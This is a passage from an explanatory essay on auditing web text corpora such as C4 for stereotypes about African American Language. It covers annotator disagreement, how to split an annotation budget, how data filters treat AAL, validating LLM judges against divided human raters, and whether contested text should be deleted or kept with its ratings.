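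Comparisons can also be more reliable than the percentages themselves. An annotator who is too strict will flag too many texts both in C4.EN and in the version without the block list, so much of the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on screening drug candidates, gives the algebra for a classifier that makes errors at the same rate in two samples:

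observed difference = *J* × true difference

Since *J* is at most 1, errors of this kind can shrink a difference but not enlarge it. If the annotators had no information about stereotypes, the expected difference would be zero. The 16-point gap between 24.5% in C4.EN and 40.7% in the unfiltered texts is therefore some evidence that their ratings reflect a real difference between the texts.

It is weak evidence, though. Only a quarter of the sample came from the unfiltered version, so the most heavily weighted band has only about 12 rated AAL texts from that version. If the bands have the same relative sizes in both versions, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The 19-point gap in appropriateness has a similar margin. Deleting pages with obscene words probably has some effect on how many texts people find inappropriate, but these ratings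 can't show how large it is.

The error rates may also differ between the two versions. If annotators tend to mistake obscenity for stereotyping, they will wrongly flag more of the unfiltered texts than of the filtered ones and exaggerate the gap.

The meaning of "unfiltered" is also unclear. One caption in the study applies the word only to the documents that the block list removed, not to the whole corpus before filtering. If the 40.7% refers only to removed documents, the rate for the whole corpus before filtering would be about 30%.

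Using the same annotators for both sides of a comparison helps only if they judge the difference similarly. Sadab and Sakhawat's three annotators rated the same output from the same eight models, yet leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases. The annotators' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models. For C4, a table of each annotator's rates for filtered and unfiltered text would show whether all three saw a gap in the same direction.

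### What an audit should report

Readers could judge a figure like 24.5% much more easily if the audit also reported four things:

1. *The overlap for each question.* This means the number of texts that each pair of annotators both rated on that question. A study may have 50 shared texts but only 14 with two stereotype ratings.
2. *Each annotator's flag rate.* The audit should also give the number of texts behind each rate. Without these, nobody can tell whether 25% is a common view or the average of one strict person and two lenient ones.
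3. *Intervals.* One should cover the choice of texts, and another the choice of annotators if the audit makes a claim about a whole community.
4. *The original ratings.* On a four-point scale, 24.5% could consist mostly of 2s or mostly of 3s. Readers may also prefer a different cutoff, such as counting only the 3s.

Researchers have made similar demands before. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluations in language research didn't report enough detail for readers to interpret the results. Khurana and colleagues describe calls for researchers to release raw annotations, because combining them into one label hides disagreement.

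The raw ratings should include an anonymous code for each annotator that stays the same across texts, because treating one person's ratings as if they came from many people makes a result look more certain than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real safety and toxicity ratings. In one toxicity dataset, a comparison based on accuracy needed 500 ratings to reach statistical significance when the simulation ignored annotators' identities, and 2,500 when it kept each batch of texts with the people who had rated it.

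The C4 study could report most of this without collecting new data, since the researchers must know who rated which text to have calculated kappa.

### More texts or more annotators

A researcher with a fixed budget can pay for more texts, more annotators or more ratings of each text. The uncertainty in an average flag rate has three parts, which add up roughly as follows:

variance = differences between annotators ÷ number of annotators + differences between texts ÷ number of texts + everything else ÷ number of ratings

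More texts reduce the second and third parts but do not change the first. The table shows the effect, assuming that AAL speakers flag 25% of texts on average, with the same standard deviation of 18 points as in the invented case. The last row also assumes a kappa of 0.2.

| Annotators | Ratings from each | Different texts | Total ratings | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 360 | 46 points |
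| 3 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 45 points |
| 12 | 30 | 360 | 360 | 12 points |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 360 | 7 points |
| 36 | 10 | 120, each rated three times | 360 | 8 points |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from three annotators reduces the margin by one point, whereas dividing the original 360 ratings among 36 people reduces it from 46 points to 7. Sadab and Sakhawat reach a similar conclusion for ranking models. Three annotators would not have produced a reliable ranking even with 500,000 sentences, but 27 could have with the original 290.

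In the last two rows, having three people rate each text adds only about a point to the margin, and it provides 360 pairs of ratings for measuring agreement. Ignoring differences in strictness, giving each text *r* ratings instead of one multiplies the variance from the choice of texts by 1 + (*r* − 1) × kappa. When kappa is near zero, a second rating of the same text is almost as useful for estimating the average as a first rating of a new one. At a kappa of 0.75, rating every text twice would increase this variance by three quarters, because the second rating mostly repeats the first.

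Published advice on whether to rate more texts or collect more ratings per text seems contradictory, mainly because the studies have different aims. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label each for as many texts as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per text can be too few for comparing models, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

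In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) explain part of the conflict. They simulated many ways to divide a budget between the number of texts and the number of raters per text, and found that the best division depends on how researchers score the models. Summarizing that work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that more texts are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion. The smallest workable budget was often no more than 1,000 ratings, nearly always with more than ten ratings per text.

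All of these studies compare models, so their numbers don't carry over directly to an audit of C4. An auditor who wants an average flag rate should recruit many AAL speakers and give each a modest number of texts. An auditor who also wants to know which texts divide people needs many ratings of each one. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests saving effort by assigning more annotators to texts likely to split opinion and fewer to the rest. The auditor would then have to average the ratings within each text before averaging across texts, so that the contested texts didn't count more than the others.

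To estimate a true share, the auditor needs to give annotators a written definition of what counts as a stereotype, not just recruit more annotators. Several of them have to rate the same texts so that the auditor can check whether they apply the definition the same way. Correcting for rating errors also requires some texts with a settled answer, such as a set that AAL speakers have discussed and decided together.

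Splitting the C4 annotation into two stages would save money. Annotators agree well about whether a text contains AAL, so one or two trained people could screen the sample for it. A much larger group would then rate only the texts found to contain AAL. Everyone in that group would also reach the stereotype question for each text they received.

AAL speakers don't need training in linguistics to say whether a text makes fun of how they talk. That training matters most for recognising AAL features, which is the screeners' job. Finding 36 AAL speakers is harder than finding three, and requiring all of them to have the training would make it harder still.

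## Using contested labels to train classifiers and filter corpora

Even 36 annotators could read only a tiny part of C4. Rating all 365 million documents in C4.EN once would cost about $137 million, at one document a minute and the C4 study's rate of $22.50 an hour. Auditors therefore ask people to rate a sample, then use a program to score the rest. Developers can then delete every document whose score crosses some threshold, but by that point most of the information about which annotators disagreed with each other has been lost.

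### From three ratings to a deletion

Suppose three AAL speakers rate a rap lyric for stereotype and give it 3, 2 and 0. Two of the ratings are in the upper half of the scale, so a researcher who uses the majority rating labels the lyric stereotypical. The lyric then gets the same label as a parody that all three speakers rated 3.

A classifier trained on such labels might give a similar lyric a score of 0.7. This score estimates the probability that the majority label is "stereotypical", not the share of AAL speakers who would object to the lyric. If 60% of speakers objected to every lyric of this kind, a large enough panel would nearly always label them stereotypical, and the score should approach 1. If the developer sets a threshold of, say, 0.5, the program deletes the lyric scored 0.7, and anyone who later trains a model on the corpus has no way to find out that one annotator saw nothing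 wrong with it.

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the classifier. If three annotators each flag a quarter of the texts and their choices overlap only by chance, at least two of them will flag 16% of the texts, and at least one will flag 58%. By the C4 study's figures, roughly 25,000 documents in the rated part of C4.EN contain AAL. At those rates, a filter that perfectly matched the majority label would delete about 4,000 of them, while one that deleted every document flagged by any annotator would delete nearly 15,000.

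Most of the C4 texts had only one annotator, so they have no majority label. A classifier trained on these ratings would learn a mixture of three people's ideas of a stereotype, and nobody could tell from its scores which idea led it to flag a particular page. A filter that wrongly flagged even 1% of C4.EN would remove 3.65 million documents, 13 times as many as the AAL subset contains.

### Measuring regard instead of stereotype

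Some researchers automate a narrower question. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, measured regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a person, in sentences from Common Crawl. Their pipeline has two steps:

1. *Find the people.* A program searches for 97 keywords in ten classes, such as race, religion and disability. A small language model then checks that the keyword refers to a person, which rules out phrases like "blind date" and "Asian cuisine".
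2. *Classify the regard.* Another small model labels the sentence positive, negative or neutral towards that person. Positive covers good character, ability and achievement. Negative covers bad character, lack of ability and illegal acts.

Both small models learned from labels that a larger language model, Mixtral, had produced. For the first step, the small model and Mixtral agreed with an average kappa of 0.59. People also annotated a few of the attributes, and their agreement with each other and with the models was between 0.56 and 0.70. The regard classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test set that two versions of Mixtral had checked, which shows that it copies Mixtral well. Udagawa and colleagues report no similar human check for regard, so it is unknown whether people would agree with Mixtral's regard labels.

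The team started with more than three million documents and analysed up to 100,000 sentences per attribute. Among the racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. This may be partly because writers often mention that someone is white in stories about racism. The team also looked for words that were unusually common with a group and usually came with one kind of regard. For "arab", these included "generosity" on the positive side and "terrorist" on the negative side. For nationalities, the top 50 words on this measure included two to four times as many known stereotypes as the top 50 by frequency alone, but still covered at most 14% of the stereotypes on the reference list.

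Regard is easier to specify than stereotype because the question concerns one identified person in one sentence. A rater doesn't have to know whether a belief is widespread, whether it applies to a whole group or whether the writer endorses it. But those things make a text a stereotype, and the pipeline's examples show what regard labels miss. It gives a positive label to a sentence admiring the manners and politeness of Japanese people, although this is a familiar generalisation. It also gives a positive label to a sentence about a man who loved a woman "although she was overweight".

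For "black", the words associated with negative regard include "cops", "breathe" and "shot", which suggests that the pipeline counted reports of police killings as negative regard. Such reports describe something terrible that happened to a person rather than express a low opinion of them.

An audit of AAL would also miss most texts that imitate AAL, because they don't name a group. The "ball out" advertisement contains none of the keywords, so the pipeline would never score it.

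Udagawa and colleagues distinguish biased text from toxic text, which is harmful by itself. A news report about a protest against racist white police officers is harmless, but a corpus full of such reports might teach a model that white people are racist. They therefore propose removing negative sentences only until they make up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. This cut the probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people to 19% of its earlier value, and of "terrorist" in one about Arab people to 46%.

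This thinning is close to deletion, because a developer has to remove about 96% of negative sentences to reduce them from 20% to 1%. One sentence the team marks for thinning reports that three white men shouted racist comments as they assaulted someone. A model trained on few such reports would learn less about racist violence. The team did not train a model on the thinned text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is also unknown.

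### How 16 filters score AAL

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that developers have used or considered for pretraining data. Some detect English, some detect toxic language, and others score quality, for example by comparing a page with Wikipedia or asking a language model to rate it. The team ran them on more than 200,000 documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of Common Crawl text. The demographic classifier had given half of these documents a probability of at least 0.8 of being AAL, and the other half a probability of at least 0.8 of being WME.

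Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL documents lower average scores than WME documents, so they are more likely to remove AAL. Two of the three that did not were trained with Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL.

The team then compared three kinds of AAL: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two kinds, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. This is encouraging, since conversation is the closest of the three to everyday AAL. However, few such transcripts exist online, so they make up little of the text being filtered. The comparison also included no WME conversations, so it doesn't show whether filters treat transcribed speech in the two varieties equally.

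The RedPajama-v2 result has a weakness, because annotators found AAL in fewer than a third of the C4 texts that the classifier scored this highly. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents classified as AAL contained none. Many may have been lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should score poorly. The documents classified as AAL were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect some filters.

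Average scores don't show how many documents a developer would lose, either. A filter that deletes the lowest-scoring tenth of a corpus could remove similar shares of two groups of documents with different average scores. The experiment is good evidence that most filters disfavour text the classifier labels as AAL, but weaker evidence that they disfavour text AAL speakers would recognise as their own. Running the filters on the documents in which annotators had confirmed AAL would be a better test.

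### Which people the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people so that they did not have to classify dialect. They tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

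| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's block list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

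The paper concludes that harm filters make vulnerable groups even less well represented. Its results support this for women, but not for people of post-colonial origin, who lost a smaller share of mentions to the block list than Western people of the same gender. By these figures, the block list reduced women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText filter, which selects for quality rather than safety, raised it to 24.7%.

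However, the losses were concentrated in particular kinds of text. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common before filtering. A developer may want those pages removed. The study counts only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects pages by or about anyone else.

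Filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check, a program used to clean another corpus, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Choosing a filter therefore means choosing one definition of harm, much as choosing an annotator does. Quality filters are no substitute, since the one based on Wikipedia kept at least 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

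Outsiders often cannot check how developers filter training data for harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Checking a language-model judge against people who disagree

An auditor can also ask a language model to judge each text directly, without training a classifier. Researchers usually validate such a judge by comparing its answers with the majority label from a few people. On contested questions, a judge can score well by matching one group's view. If 60% of AAL speakers think that lyrics about guns stereotype Black people, a judge that flags every such lyric will match the majority each time and get a perfect score, even though 40% of speakers disagree with every flag.

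Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, used GPT-5.1 to find stereotypes about humans in posts by AI agents. Three students labelled 280 of the items. On whether a sentence stated a stereotype, the students' average kappa with one another was 0.60, and GPT-5.1's kappa with their majority label was 0.63. GPT-5.1's kappa with another model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.80.

Raw agreement was 90.2% for both the models and the students. The models' kappa is higher because most of the students' items were stereotypical, which put the students' chance agreement at about 75%, compared with 50% for the models. Even if the models did agree more often, they would not necessarily be right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on language-model judges, warns that the judges' higher agreement on contested tasks such as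 hate speech can hide useful differences among people.

Comparing a judge with the majority also makes the judge look better than it is, because a majority or median evens out individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each human rater with the median of the others. It used human ratings from software engineering, such as ratings of code summaries. On how well a summary covered Python code, people reached an alpha of 0.75 under this comparison, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.54 and GPT-5.5 0.46.

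On the summaries that all three raters had scored differently, the models appeared to beat people. GPT-4-turbo, an older judge, reached 0.41 for Python and 0.45 for Java, while human agreement was close to zero. He and colleagues then replaced the judge with a person and counted a summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed. The person also appeared to beat those two raters, by 0.39 for Python and 0.48 for Java, a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo's on the same summaries. Choosing texts because two raters disagreed guarantees that those two look inconsistent, so almost any third rater looks good by comparison.

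A judge's overall score can also hide poor performance on divisive texts. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each chatbot reply, and all five matched for only about a quarter of the replies. On a graded scale, the judge's agreement with the most common label was 0.63 for those replies but 0.34 when only two of the five people had chosen that label.

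For contested questions, the full spread of human ratings is a better target. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the share of annotators who would give a text a particular label, such as hate speech. They tested open models from early 2025 with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On a random sample of posts from the social network Gab, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement about hate speech averaged about 0.4. A much smaller model trained on human labels reached 0.55.

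They also tested posts on which a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The models' predictions for hate speech were typically off by 21 to 24 percentage points, and the best result was off by 17.0. Always predicting an even split would have been off by less than 17 points. That guess couldn't identify contested posts in a corpus, but the comparison shows how poorly the models predicted the split among annotators.

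A method that is better at predicting how annotators split can be worse at predicting their majority label. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model for a percentage with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking for a percentage predicted the split better in 98% of comparisons on contested texts, but predicted the majority label better in only 28% of comparisons on ordinary ones. Models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer, as in mathematics, did worse on contested texts than similar models without that training. The team read some of the explanations and found that those from the reasoning models were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

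An auditor can't assume that an LLM judge's uncertainty measures human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two on 1,000 chatbot answers. The spread of the model's scores was weakly correlated with the spread of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person better matches the rest. This is more demanding than reporting a single accuracy figure, but someone with a minority view will match the others poorly, so a model that shares the majority's view can score higher than that person without reflecting the minority view at all.

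### Deleting text or keeping it with its ratings

The best argument for filtering on imperfect labels is that developers who keep every contested text are also taking a side, that of the people who didn't object, and their models may learn to repeat caricatures. A filter can also improve a corpus overall even if it misjudges many individual texts. C4's crude block list may have done this by reducing the share of objectionable AAL texts, although the rated samples were too small to be sure.

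Wrongly deleting text does more harm when a variety is scarce. Losing 10,000 pages of ordinary WME would hardly matter, but the same number would be about two fifths of the C4.EN documents estimated to contain AAL in the rated bands. Text that is unfit to generate can also be useful for training, so even a correct label isn't enough to decide whether to delete it.

Developers can keep the text and attach scores to it instead of removing it. RedPajama-v2 includes precomputed scores from many filters, so each developer can choose which filters to apply and how strictly. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the makers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used that information later in development. A corpus could include human ratings in the same way.

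Keeping contested text in the corpus with scores attached has drawbacks too. Only a small sample would have human ratings, and the rest would need predicted ones, which are least reliable where people disagree most. Developers in a hurry might ignore the scores, or apply one default threshold, which would have the same result as deletion. The corpus would also still distribute text that some people find degrading.

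A reasonable policy is to delete text only for reasons annotators agree on, and to keep the rest with its ratings. The C4 annotators agreed fairly well about which texts looked machine-written, so a developer could remove much of that text without deciding what counts as a stereotype. The lyric rated 3, 2 and 0 would stay in the corpus with all three ratings attached. Someone building a children's tutor could leave out anything that at least one person had flagged, while someone building a moderation system could train on all of it.
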